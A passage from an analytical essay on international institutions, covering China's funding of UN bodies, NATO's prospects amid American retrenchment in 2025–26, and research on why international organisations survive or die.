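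The International Organization for Mediation is more substantial because it has a treaty, members and a headquarters. Thirty-three countries signed its founding convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, and it opened that October. It offers to mediate disputes between states, and between states and foreign companies, if both sides agree. A mediator cannot impose a decision, so mediation could not produce a ruling against China like the 2016 South China Sea award. The organisation could become a parallel institution to the international courts, but its members can still use them.

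### What China did when America stopped paying

China's contributions were already rising fast from a low level before the American cuts. *China in the Multilateral Development System* (Mitchell 2026), a Center for Global Development study, finds that China's payments to development banks, UN bodies and specialised funds grew more than tenfold after 2010. They reached $3.02 billion in 2024, of which about $2.5 billion went to UN organisations, according to Коммерсантъ's *Китай за 15 лет в 10 раз нарастил вложения в мировые институты* (2026). Only 11 percent of the UN money was voluntary, compared with 70 percent of America's. The recent increase has gone largely to the development banks' funds for poor countries, above all the World Bank's. China gives only modestly to the specialised funds.

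Foot and Haug put the much larger American contribution to the whole UN system at more than $14 billion in 2024, of which a little over $3 billion was compulsory. The other $11 billion or so was voluntary, compared with roughly $275 million in voluntary payments from China. To replace even half of the American voluntary money, China would have to pay about 20 times its 2024 amount. Other donors were also cutting back. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that total contributions fell by 15 percent in 2024, to $91.3 billion.

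China has taken on a larger role mainly in the World Health Organization. In May 2025, after the United States announced its withdrawal, China pledged $500 million over five years, which the Lowy Institute says makes China the agency's largest donor. The pledge comes to about $100 million a year, compared with the more than $600 million a year the United States had been giving. Mitchell's study also concludes that higher Chinese payments to the WHO and other UN-linked bodies do not make up for the American cuts.

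China has sometimes worsened the UN's cash shortage by paying its dues late. Dues are payable by the end of January, but China's arrived on 27 December in 2024 and on 29 October in 2025. The United States had not paid its 2025 dues by 10 December that year. China has also supported cuts to the UN's budget, which puts its position closer to that of other large donors than to that of the developing countries it says it speaks for.

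So far, China has behaved more like a free-rider at the UN, one that eventually pays what the rules require and adds money where it has a particular interest. Its late payments could be the hold-up that Kastner and colleagues would expect from a member the UN cannot do without, but China was already paying late in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and it has not tied the money to any public demand.

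### Beijing's account and the sceptics' reply

The Chinese government presents itself as a defender of the post-war order. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Xi promised in 2017 that China would "never seek hegemony". A government white paper calls "true multilateralism" the only way forward. Comment Central's *Engaging China in a post liberal order* interprets this as support for the UN system over smaller groups that might exclude China. On this account, American tariffs and withdrawals threaten the order. The WTO record supports that to a fair degree. The account is weakest on the South China Sea, where China rejects a binding award made under the UN's rules.

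Sceptics think China has used the wealth it gained inside the system to undercut parts of it. The National Interest's *Without Reform and Cooperation with China, the International System Cannot Hold* lists their evidence, including the South China Sea, the terms of trade, and the harassment of foreign governments and companies. Fravel (2025), in *China*, sees a tension within Beijing's vision, which combines respect for sovereignty with the idea that a state's influence should match its capabilities. The second idea gives great powers special privileges, which conflicts with the equality that small neighbours hope for.

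Ikenberry has become warier too. In *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, he and Darren Lim examine how an order led by China could produce illiberal outcomes. Brookings' *China and the challenge to global order* recommends that the United States gather a wide group of states to defend the order's core purposes. That remedy assumes the United States still wants the order, but Foot and Haug find that Trump and Xi partly agree about the UN, since both want weaker international officials and less emphasis on liberal norms.

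| Area | What China has done | Does it want to keep the regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council and UN Charter | Joined | Yes, since it has a veto and the Charter protects sovereignty |
| Trade | Joined, with some coercion | Yes, and it helped replace the appeals court |
| IMF and World Bank | Joined, and built alternatives | Yes, with more votes |
| Human rights | Reforming from within | It wants the bodies, but with different norms |
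| UN development and health work | Joined, and pays selectively | Yes, but not at America's former level of spending |
| Law of the sea | Joined, then rejected a binding award | Only the parts that suit it |

The human rights regime looks the most likely to be hollowed out, because the United States has left the Human Rights Council and China, the strongest newcomer, wants to change its norms. In trade, China's success may drive away the regime's other supporters. Ikenberry told Maben that China's trade surplus had reached $1.2 trillion and that Beijing was not doing enough to expand its domestic market. China can obey WTO rulings and still leave other members with so many struggling industries that they stop supporting open trade.

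## Can NATO survive an American retreat?

China could take over some of what the United States gives up in the UN or the World Bank, but NATO has no rising member that could do the same. Its other members are mostly European countries that have relied on American protection for decades. If the United States retreats, they must replace that protection or do without it. The United States stayed in NATO after the alliance lost its enemy in 1991, but since 2025 it has been pulling back while the alliance again has an enemy in Russia.

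### The 1949 bargain

Twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each member promises to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". European governments wanted a firmer commitment to fight, but American negotiators refused because the Senate would not give up Congress's power to declare war, much as Lodge had refused in 1919. A member could therefore send only medical supplies and claim to have met its legal obligation.

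Leaving is also legally easy. Since 1969, Article 13 has let any member withdraw one year after notifying the American government, which keeps the treaty's official records.

The promise became more believable after the Korean War began in 1950. The allies set up an integrated command under an American general, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), and the United States sent four more divisions to Germany. A Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers within hours, so a president could hardly have stayed out. The United States bound itself more by where it placed troops and staff officers than by law. An ally can leave the integrated command without leaving the treaty, as France did from 1966 to 2009.

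In December 2023 Congress tried to stop presidents from taking America out of NATO on their own. Section 1250A of that year's defence authorisation act bars a president from suspending or leaving the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also forbids spending public money on a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. One of its two main sponsors was Marco Rubio, then a senator and now secretary of state.

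No court has ruled on the statute. The American constitution explains how to make treaties but not how to end them, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end the defence treaty with Taiwan by himself. Congress had not forbidden Carter to act, so a president who left NATO in defiance of the statute would have a weaker case. But the statute restricts only withdrawal from the treaty. It does not oblige a president to keep troops in Europe or to fight when someone attacks an ally.

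### Losing the enemy

Realists, who explain alliances mainly by shared threats, expected NATO to fade with the Soviet Union. John Mearsheimer argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that the Soviet threat held NATO together and that, without it, the United States would probably leave Europe and the alliance might break up. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1993 that NATO's days were not numbered, "but its years are".

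The United States cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 troops to about 100,000 by the mid-1990s, but NATO's members found new work for the alliance. They bombed Bosnian Serb positions in 1995, led a peacekeeping force of about 60,000 in Bosnia, and fought Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. They also admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic that year.

In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), the political scientist Celeste Wallander accepted Keohane's point that an existing institution is easier to keep than a new one is to build, but noted that this is true only if the old one can do the new job. She borrowed from economics the distinction between specific and general assets, which Williamson had done much to develop. A press that stamps the doors of one car model is scrap when the model is discontinued, but a lathe can make parts for something else. An institution's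 rules, staff and procedures can likewise be specific to one threat or general enough for other purposes.

| Asset | Type | Use after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent council of ambassadors | General | Members consulted there on the Yugoslav wars and met former enemies through new partnerships |
| Joint force planning | General | Members could still see one another's military plans, and applicants learned the same methods |
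| Integrated command and common procedures | General | Officers from many countries ran the Bosnian and Kosovo operations |
| Heavy forces lined up to defend West Germany | Specific | Members cut them or tried to make them more mobile |
| Short-range nuclear weapons for use against a Soviet advance | Specific | The United States withdrew those launched from the ground |

NATO had so many general assets partly because its members had also used it to manage relations among themselves. When West Germany rearmed in 1955, for example, allied command over its army reassured its neighbours. An alliance that dealt only with an outside enemy would have had less need for its members to see each other's plans. The Warsaw Pact is a rough contrast, since its command had largely served Soviet control and its members dissolved it in 1991, once they were free to choose.

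A difficulty with Wallander's explanation is that any asset looks general once someone finds a new use for it. To predict survival, a researcher would have to classify the assets before the threat disappears.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued instead that NATO had lasted because the United States wanted to keep its influence over European foreign and military policy. He saw the alliance's survival as evidence of what a strong state can do with an institution, not of the institution's own strength. The Quincy Institute's *Revitalizing the Transatlantic Alliance* offers a third explanation, that the alliance drifted towards preserving its own bureaucracy.

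Wallander explains how NATO's members could run a Bosnian operation through the alliance, and Waltz explains why the United States, its strongest member, wanted to. We cannot tell from the 1990s whether NATO's usable assets would have been enough without American commitment, because that commitment was never in doubt. The Quincy Institute reports that the United States pays only about one-sixth of NATO's common budget. The other members could easily replace that money and keep the headquarters open. They would have much more trouble replacing American forces, so an American retreat is more likely to weaken NATO militarily than to close it.

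### The American retreat, 2025–26

Some US actions since 2025 look like attempts to share costs, while others, such as its pressure on Denmark over Greenland, look like domination. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Trump refused to rule out using force to take the island from Denmark, a founding member of NATO. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) describes repeated threats of annexation and a months-long standoff.

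Denmark, Greenland and the United States settled the dispute on 22 September 2026. The resulting *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs) reaffirms Danish sovereignty and amends a 1951 defence agreement. According to The Brussels Times' *Denmark, Greenland and US sign security agreement* (2026), it expands the American military presence, limits that of rival powers, and keeps Greenland in NATO if the island becomes independent. Denmark kept its territory, but it had to negotiate under threat from the ally that was supposed to protect it. The 1951 agreement already allowed American bases, so the United States may have been able to get most of what it gained by asking.

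The demand for more European spending is closer to burden-sharing. At The Hague in June 2025, nearly all members promised to raise military and security spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. European members and Canada spent over $139 billion more on core defence in 2025, according to *NATO Summit of Heads of State and Government Declaration issued*, from Türkiye's Directorate of Communications. The free-riders did start paying, as Arthur Stein had predicted, although Russia's war in Ukraine gave them their own strong reason to do so.

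In February 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan it calls "NATO 3.0". The National Interest (2026) describes it as classic retrenchment, in which the United States hands the main responsibility for conventional defence to the Europeans and keeps its nuclear role. According to *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026), Britain and Italy will also each take over a joint command from the United States, and Germany and Poland will take turns leading a third. But the United States keeps the top post and is taking over the maritime command from Britain, so it will lead the alliance's land, air and naval commands.

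At their annual summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, NATO members reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 and pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine for the year (NATO, *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, 2026). *The Ankara Summit*, by the Polish research institute PISM, reports contracts worth more than $50 billion, including deals to build American missiles in Germany and Poland. These contracts give American companies a stake in European rearmament.

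Troop numbers are stronger evidence than declarations. The United States has roughly 80,000 troops in Europe. According to Cook's *'European Hunger Games'* (2026), it said in spring 2026 that it would withdraw about 5,000 from Germany, and in May about 4,000 soldiers did not leave for Poland as planned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a wider review in June. By September the Pentagon was considering options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 troops, according to an NBC report cited in Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026).

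By mid-November, allies expected a cut of only about 5,000 troops. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) says the expected cut shrank because Washington was pleased with higher European spending and the Pentagon had realised how much its war against Iran depended on European bases. Italy and Spain had demonstrated that dependence in March, when Italy stopped American bombers from landing in Sicily and Spain closed its airspace and two shared bases to aircraft involved in the war.

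Congress had also barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. A cut of 5,000 from 80,000 would leave 75,000, slightly under that limit. Großwald points out that the limit applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, so it is a much weaker barrier than the statute on withdrawal. The Pentagon had still not published the review by 1 December.

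In October the dispute moved to intelligence. On the 12th, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine and selling it weapons unless it ended its strikes on Russian energy sites. Two days later, Ukrainian officials said that some important intelligence appeared to have stopped, according to Livingstone's *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026). Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* reports that Trump said sharing continued.

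Fix and Fiott treat the suspension as a fact and say it especially affected early warnings of ballistic missiles. Lastovyria (2026), in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, found no official confirmation that intelligence for military missions was cut off, but reported that missiles struck Kyiv before the alarms sounded and that Europe had no substitute. Ukraine is not a NATO member, so none of this broke Article 5, but allies that depend on the same American satellites and analysts could see what a cutoff would mean for them.

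The differences over Russia have continued since. Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, on 25 November, and NATO published a joint statement urging Russia not to expand the war. King (2026) noted in *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* that Trump's own version urged "Russia and Ukraine" not to do so. On 2 December, Rubio met the other foreign ministers in Brussels while allies disagreed over a Polish call to shoot down Russian missiles before they enter NATO airspace, according to Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026).

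### What Europe can replace

Fix and Fiott, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, set out three ways in which Europe could organise its defence.

| Model | Who would organise defence | American role | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More European NATO | The existing alliance, with Europeans leading conventional defence | Nuclear guarantee | It depends on Europeans still trusting that guarantee |
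| European defence union | The EU, under the mutual defence clause in its own treaty | Little or none | The EU would have to develop its own defence structure, and Britain, Norway and Turkey are not members |
| European defence coalition | A lasting group of willing states, including Ukraine | Little or none | It would lack central planning and decision-making in a crisis |

They expect some combination of the three. The first would adapt NATO. The other two would create a parallel institution, and NATO might continue beside it with little to do. Fix and Fiott think the EU would be the better choice if the United States withdrew mostly or entirely.

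All three models need soldiers and equipment. Brookings' *How can a ‘Europeanized NATO’ defend Europe with reduced American support?* (2026) concludes that Europe is broadly on track to replace the conventional capabilities that the United States plans to withdraw, and might fill many of the gaps by 2029. Most military intelligence services expect Russia to have a fully equipped army of 1.5 million by then. European armies would still be short of people, and would still be built around a command structure that the United States has provided for 70 years.

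If war came before the replacements were ready, Brookings expects a much cruder defence. Without enough air and space surveillance, European armies could not rely on fast manoeuvre to retake ground. They would have to hold their positions with large numbers of drones, send out foot patrols to find the enemy, and use ammunition at a rate their present stocks could not support for long.

Other estimates are longer. Charles Kupchan, a former White House official, thinks new spending will take a decade or more to fill the significant gaps (*Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Europeans could not replace American intelligence, long-range precision weapons or nuclear deterrence within ten years. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) considers it unrealistic to replace every American asset at all.

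| What Europe needs | When it could have it |
|---|---|
| The conventional capabilities that the United States plans to withdraw | Many by 2029 (Brookings) |
| Enough personnel and a command structure of its own | Still a problem in 2029 (Brookings) |
| American-standard intelligence and long-range strike | Not before 2035 (Carnegie Endowment) |
| A substitute for the American nuclear guarantee | Not before 2035 (Carnegie Endowment) |

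These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Brookings mainly counts what the United States intends to remove, while the others count what Europe would lack if America removed everything or refused to use it. A planned handover might take three years, but a sudden break would leave gaps for at least ten.

### Command and the nuclear guarantee

A European general could do most of SACEUR's job. But every SACEUR since 1951 has been an American officer, and today he also commands all American forces in Europe. Fix and Fiott explain that this double role links the American nuclear chain of command to NATO's nuclear planning. This role also lets allies take part in nuclear sharing, in which their aircraft would carry American bombs in a war, without violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A European SACEUR would break the link, and they suggest that the United States could take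 the deputy's post to preserve part of it.

The nuclear guarantee is harder still to hand over, because it is one government's promise to risk its own cities for another country. The remaining members could go on using Wallander's general assets, which belong to the alliance, but the American president controls the nuclear guarantee. Britain and France could only make promises of their own, backed by much smaller forces. In 2025 Britain had an estimated 225 warheads and France 290, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. In July 2025 the two countries agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces, and in March 2026 President Macron offered to discuss the role of France's forces with other allies. Fix and Fiott conclude that the European allies are not yet ready to take collective responsibility for nuclear deterrence.

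A guarantee can deter an enemy without satisfying the people it protects. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if the guarantor did nothing and lose 90 if it responded. The attacker would lose on average if the chance of a response were above 10 percent. An ally that faces destruction will want a much higher chance. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, put the figures at 5 percent to deter the Russians and 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

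Smaller attacks are harder to deter. If an attacker would gain 2 by seizing a border town but lose 3 if it met a limited response, the chance of a response has to be above 40 percent to deter the attack. Doubts about America could therefore leave Europe safe from an invasion but exposed to probing attacks.

### Survival or hollowing out

Kupchan thinks NATO will probably survive the Trump years intact, with a stronger European wing. The alliance has support from both American parties, bases in Europe help the United States project power into Africa and the Middle East, and transatlantic trade exceeds $2 trillion a year. The European Leadership Network's *Europeanising NATO* also expects neither collapse nor complete withdrawal, though it sees no single European leader who could fill the gap. Ikenberry told Maben that the alliance could survive even without the United States. He based this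 partly on the withdrawal statute and added that Trump could make NATO less functional without leaving it.

The former diplomats Lucas, Thomson and Vimont (2026), in *Separable, not Separate*, think this has largely happened. They accept that the Ankara summit may have done enough to deter Moscow for now. But they think European governments can no longer confidently explain how the continent would be defended, and they expect domestic polarisation to make the United States a less reliable partner for decades. They want European forces that normally work within NATO but could fight without the United States. Weiss (2026), in *Europe’s Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump*, makes a similar case for a European-run bloc.

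NATO decides by consensus, so if the United States stays but does not want to fight, it can stop the other 31 members from acting through the alliance. If it left, they could use NATO's headquarters and staff as they pleased. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, argues that Europeans need a way to act through NATO without an American veto, or they will have to build duplicate structures elsewhere. The United States would have to agree to that change, as it would to a change in IMF votes. It could therefore weaken NATO more by staying and obstructing than by leaving.

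Some important business is already moving outside NATO. Soon after the Ankara summit, a coalition of countries that support Ukraine announced in Paris that it intended to develop a joint missile defence system for Europe, although one reason to do this outside the alliance is that Ukraine is not a member. NATO members are also bargaining with Washington one at a time. Cook reports that Poland and Romania have pressed their claims to host American troops, and that Estonia has competed with Lithuania, its close ally. Their eagerness shows that they still value American protection, but it also weakens them as a group.

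Relative decline directly explains few of these events. A founder losing ground to China might well ask Europeans to take over conventional defence, hand them some commands and move its own forces to Asia, and NATO 3.0 fits that description. But threatening to annex Danish territory does not free any troops for Asia, and threatening to withhold intelligence from Ukraine was a way to use American power. The United States was also strong enough to fight a long war against Iran.

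The defection is incomplete, however. Congress has tried to limit what the president can do, and the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will make deep cuts harder. The Pentagon also has reason to stay because it needs the bases, but that need depends heavily on the Iran war. The expected cut of 5,000 troops is therefore a poor guide to how many the United States will keep in Europe after the war.

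## Which organisations last, and which design features help them?

NATO has lasted for more than 75 years, but this does not prove that its permanent staff, joint command and large membership kept it going, because alliances that ended may have had those features too. Several researchers have therefore counted defunct organisations as well as surviving ones.

### How often organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) checked whether 561 organisations founded by governments between 1815 and 2005 still existed in 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had been inactive for more than ten years. By that definition, 218 (39 percent) had died, at an average age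 of 23.

This figure overstates how often cooperation ends. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, as the UN replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or joined them. Without those 101, the death rate is about 21 percent.

International organisations die most often around political upheavals. About 29 percent of existing organisations died in the 1940s. The rate fell to 12 percent in the 1970s and 5 percent in the 1980s, then rose to 18 percent in the 1990s. A simple version of hegemonic stability theory would predict more deaths in the 1970s than in the 1990s, since America's lead narrowed in the 1970s and widened after 1989. But some of the organisations that died in the 1990s, such as the Warsaw Pact, had lost their own hegemon.

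Of the global organisations, 28 percent died, compared with 41 percent of the regional ones. Technical organisations did especially well. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or the decade after, but 17 of the 19 technical ones survived. The survivors averaged 14 members in 1914, and those that died averaged 7. Large membership may help an organisation survive, although successful organisations also attract members. Size and importance seem to protect organisations more generally, as *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major ones since 1815.

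An organisation can also exist without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, examined 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. She called an active organisation a zombie if its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic characteristics would predict. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

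Zombie organisations resemble hollowed-out ones, although some zombies never had a function to lose. Trade is also only a rough test of whether an organisation is useful. For example, the Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, achieved little in trade but built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

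### Staff and survival

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested which features predict survival in a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead only if no other body took over its work. By this stricter definition, 36 had died.

A staff of more than 50 was the best predictor of survival. For the years since 1945, a large organisation's estimated risk of dying at any given age was about a ninth of a small one's, and over the whole period studied it was about a quarter. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc.

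However, exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without them had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may look small only because few records of them survive.

The distribution of power among an organisation's members had no measurable effect on its survival, contrary to what hegemonic stability theory predicts. However, only 36 organisations died, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

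### Who leaves, and what happens next

Governments threaten to leave organisations much more often than they leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carried out only about 10 percent of their threats, and about half of those that left later returned. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal.

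Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if their power was declining relative to others'. A declining country has a reason to force a change before it loses leverage, while a rising country can wait. In the two-period example of the institutional bargain, by contrast, a declining founder should defend its rules. Both can be true, because a founder that likes the rules wants to preserve them before it weakens, and one that has come to dislike them wants to renegotiate while it still can. Relative decline may therefore be one reason founders defect.

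Most withdrawals do not kill the organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found no general link between a member's withdrawal and the organisation's death. But when a founding member left, the risk of death in the following year was about five times as high. Some founders probably left because the organisation was already failing, so their departure may not have caused all of that increase.

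The departure of an economically powerful member seemed to make survival more likely. The United States is both a founder and an economic power in many organisations, so these results imply opposite effects for an American exit. The result for powerful members is weaker evidence, because the estimated effect is so extreme that it probably arises from the fact that no organisation died in the year after such an exit. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, five eventually died.

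An organisation's survival also depends on what a departing member takes with it. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, but it cut staff, reorganised and survived. Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, announced its exit from the International Bauxite Association in 1991. The association had little influence over the market without Australia, and it dissolved later that decade.

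### Did the design keep them alive?

Organisations with many staff may last longer because staff keep them going, or because members give more staff to organisations they already want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem, known as selection. It could make organisations with more staff last longer on average even if staff had no effect on survival.

| Members' attitude | Organisations | With a large staff | Share that die |
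|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 100 | 80 | 10 percent |
| Lukewarm | 100 | 20 | 50 percent |

Of the 100 organisations with a large staff, 18 die (8 with keen members and 10 with lukewarm ones). Of the 100 with a small staff, 42 die. A researcher who could not observe the members' attitudes might conclude that hiring staff cuts the death rate by more than half.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses on amendment and withdrawal made no difference to survival. But negotiators may take more care over such clauses when they expect trouble. If risky organisations with these clauses fail as often as safe ones without them, the clauses may be working. Their effect is also hard to detect because only about a quarter of the founding treaties lacked them.

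Changes that the members did not choose provide better evidence. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, partly to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister in founding the organisation. Guyana was relatively prosperous then, but it later became poor and Georgetown became violent. The secretariat had trouble filling senior posts, and a report the organisation commissioned described it as in crisis. Gray uses this case to argue that staff quality matters, since the members did not choose Georgetown in order to weaken the secretariat.

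### Rules that follow power

Members can adjust voting power automatically with a formula. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, has used one since 2014. Most laws need the support of 55 percent of member governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The EU updates the population figures every year, so a growing country gains voting weight without the others' approval.

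A declining founder would lose votes under such a rule just when it needs them most. Members must also agree on what to count, which could be population, output or, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat, use of the service. And the formula has to be binding, unlike the IMF's quota formula.

Another way to keep rules up to date is to make them expire. In a random sample of agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied for *The Continent of International Law* (2016), more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) explains fixed terms as insurance against events that nobody can predict.

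Suppose a treaty gives two states 50 units each. In ten years, changes in technology will shift the split under the same rules to 80 and 20, but neither state knows which share it will get. Renegotiating would restore the equal split but use up 3 units of each state's share. A permanent treaty therefore gives each state an even chance of 80 or 20, while a ten-year treaty guarantees it 47. A cautious government will choose the ten-year treaty. If technology could only change the split to 52 and 48, neither state would choose a fixed term, because even the state with 48 would have more than the 47 it would get by renegotiating.

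A founder that expects to decline also expects a worse split in later bargaining, so it will want permanent rules, while rising states will want a fixed date for reopening them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a compromise between such positions. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred a permanent treaty, but Italy, West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to renounce them forever. Article X therefore set a term of 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

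Fixed terms also let members leave without formally withdrawing. When the International Tin Council's treaty expired in 1982, the United States and Brazil did not sign the next one. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price of tin, and it ended in 1990. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, so the council might have failed anyway. Only four of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 organisations ended because their treaties expired, but most organisations have no fixed term.

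### Escape and withdrawal clauses

An escape clause lets a government suspend a rule for a while without leaving the regime or abandoning its other commitments. For example, Article XIX of GATT allows a member to restrict imports temporarily if a sudden increase seriously harms its own producers or threatens to.

It is hard to set the right conditions for using such a clause. A member that invoked Article XIX had to restrict imports from all suppliers and could face demands for compensation. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments often found it easier to negotiate the "voluntary" export restraints that Keohane described. If an escape clause is too easy to use, however, governments will invoke it whenever a rule is inconvenient. GATT's separate exception for national security is much looser, which has made it easy to apply beyond its intended purpose.

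Withdrawal clauses usually require a waiting period of six months to a year, which gives the other members time to negotiate. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the fees that postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail, because it objected to the low rates for parcels from China. The members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and the United States cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The clause helped keep a founder in the union, but it also let a powerful member make demands by threatening to leave. When a large country does leave, other members may follow, as eight did after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012.

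### The Security Council's fixed seats

A high threshold for amendments protects founders from being outvoted as membership grows. The UN Charter gives the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France permanent seats on the Security Council, and each can veto its main decisions. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the UN's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members.

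Members have enlarged the UN Security Council only once, in 1965, when they raised the number of elected seats from six to ten. The UN had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat, and no country in Africa or Latin America has one. Britain and France have kept theirs, although together they have less than 2 percent of the world's people.

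The permanent members can block amendments, but disagreement among other states also hinders Security Council reform. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned jointly for permanent seats in 2005, but regional rivals such as Argentina, Italy and Pakistan opposed them. African governments had their own plan, which would also have given new permanent members a veto. None of the plans came to a vote in the General Assembly, so the permanent members did not have to block them.

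These fixed seats have protected Britain's formal position through a steep relative decline, which a formula would not have done. They may also have kept the strongest states inside. None of the five has left the UN, and an American withdrawal would mean giving up the veto. But the arrangement makes the Council look less legitimate to the countries it excludes, and it lets a permanent member block action against its own aggression, as Russia has done over Ukraine. The excluded countries have little leverage, because no other body can legally order all states to impose sanctions.

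### Independent staff and income

An organisation with its own income is less exposed when a member stops paying. The European Commission of the Danube, which several powers founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, collected dues from passing ships. It could also borrow on private markets and issue binding regulations without each member's approval.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks this authority and the commission's practical expertise help to explain why it survived the First World War when most European regional organisations did not. The winning powers removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the commission but kept it in place. It ended in 1939, when the Western powers were losing control of the region. Its income could keep it running only while governments let it operate on the river.

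Members lose some control over a secretariat that has its own money. They cannot easily correct it by cutting its budget, and the staff may keep the organisation going after it has stopped being useful. Few organisations can charge for a service as the Danube commission did, so most depend on contributions, though their staff can still look for other donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to give more.

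### Informal privileges

The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations operate under two sets of rules. The formal rules apply in ordinary times and give smaller members a real say. Informal rules let the leading state override normal procedures when its vital interests are at stake. Smaller members tolerate this because the leading state might otherwise leave. The leading state accepts fewer formal votes than its power would justify because it can intervene when it needs to.

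Stone found evidence of this in the IMF. The staff usually had considerable freedom to set loan terms, but when a country that mattered to the United States was in serious trouble, the US government could intervene to get easier terms for that country. Informal privileges also determine who leads the organisations. Every president of the World Bank has been an American and every managing director of the IMF a European, although neither organisation's founding agreement requires it.

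Suppose the leading state loses 3 units by obeying a rule in each of nine ordinary years and 60 in one year of crisis, while membership brings it 5 units every year. Over ten years, it would lose 87 by obeying the rule and gain only 50 from membership, so it would do better to leave. If the other members let it ignore the rule in the crisis, it loses only 27 and stays. But the rule then gives weak states no protection in the crisis, which was Schweller's objection to self-binding.

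Informal privileges can change faster than voting rights because they depend on what other members will tolerate. If a founder loses power, the others can stop deferring to it without amending a treaty. Informal privileges may therefore help an organisation adapt to a founder's decline, but they protect the declining founder less than voting rights do.

### How one member stopped the WTO's appeals body

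Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, its members removed this veto. A ruling now took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges served four-year terms, renewable once. Three judges heard each appeal.

However, appointing judges still required consensus, so any member could block it. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to give a South Korean judge a second term, and from 2017 the first Trump administration blocked all appointments. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case. The Biden administration continued the block. By early 2025 a group of 130 members had asked more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies.

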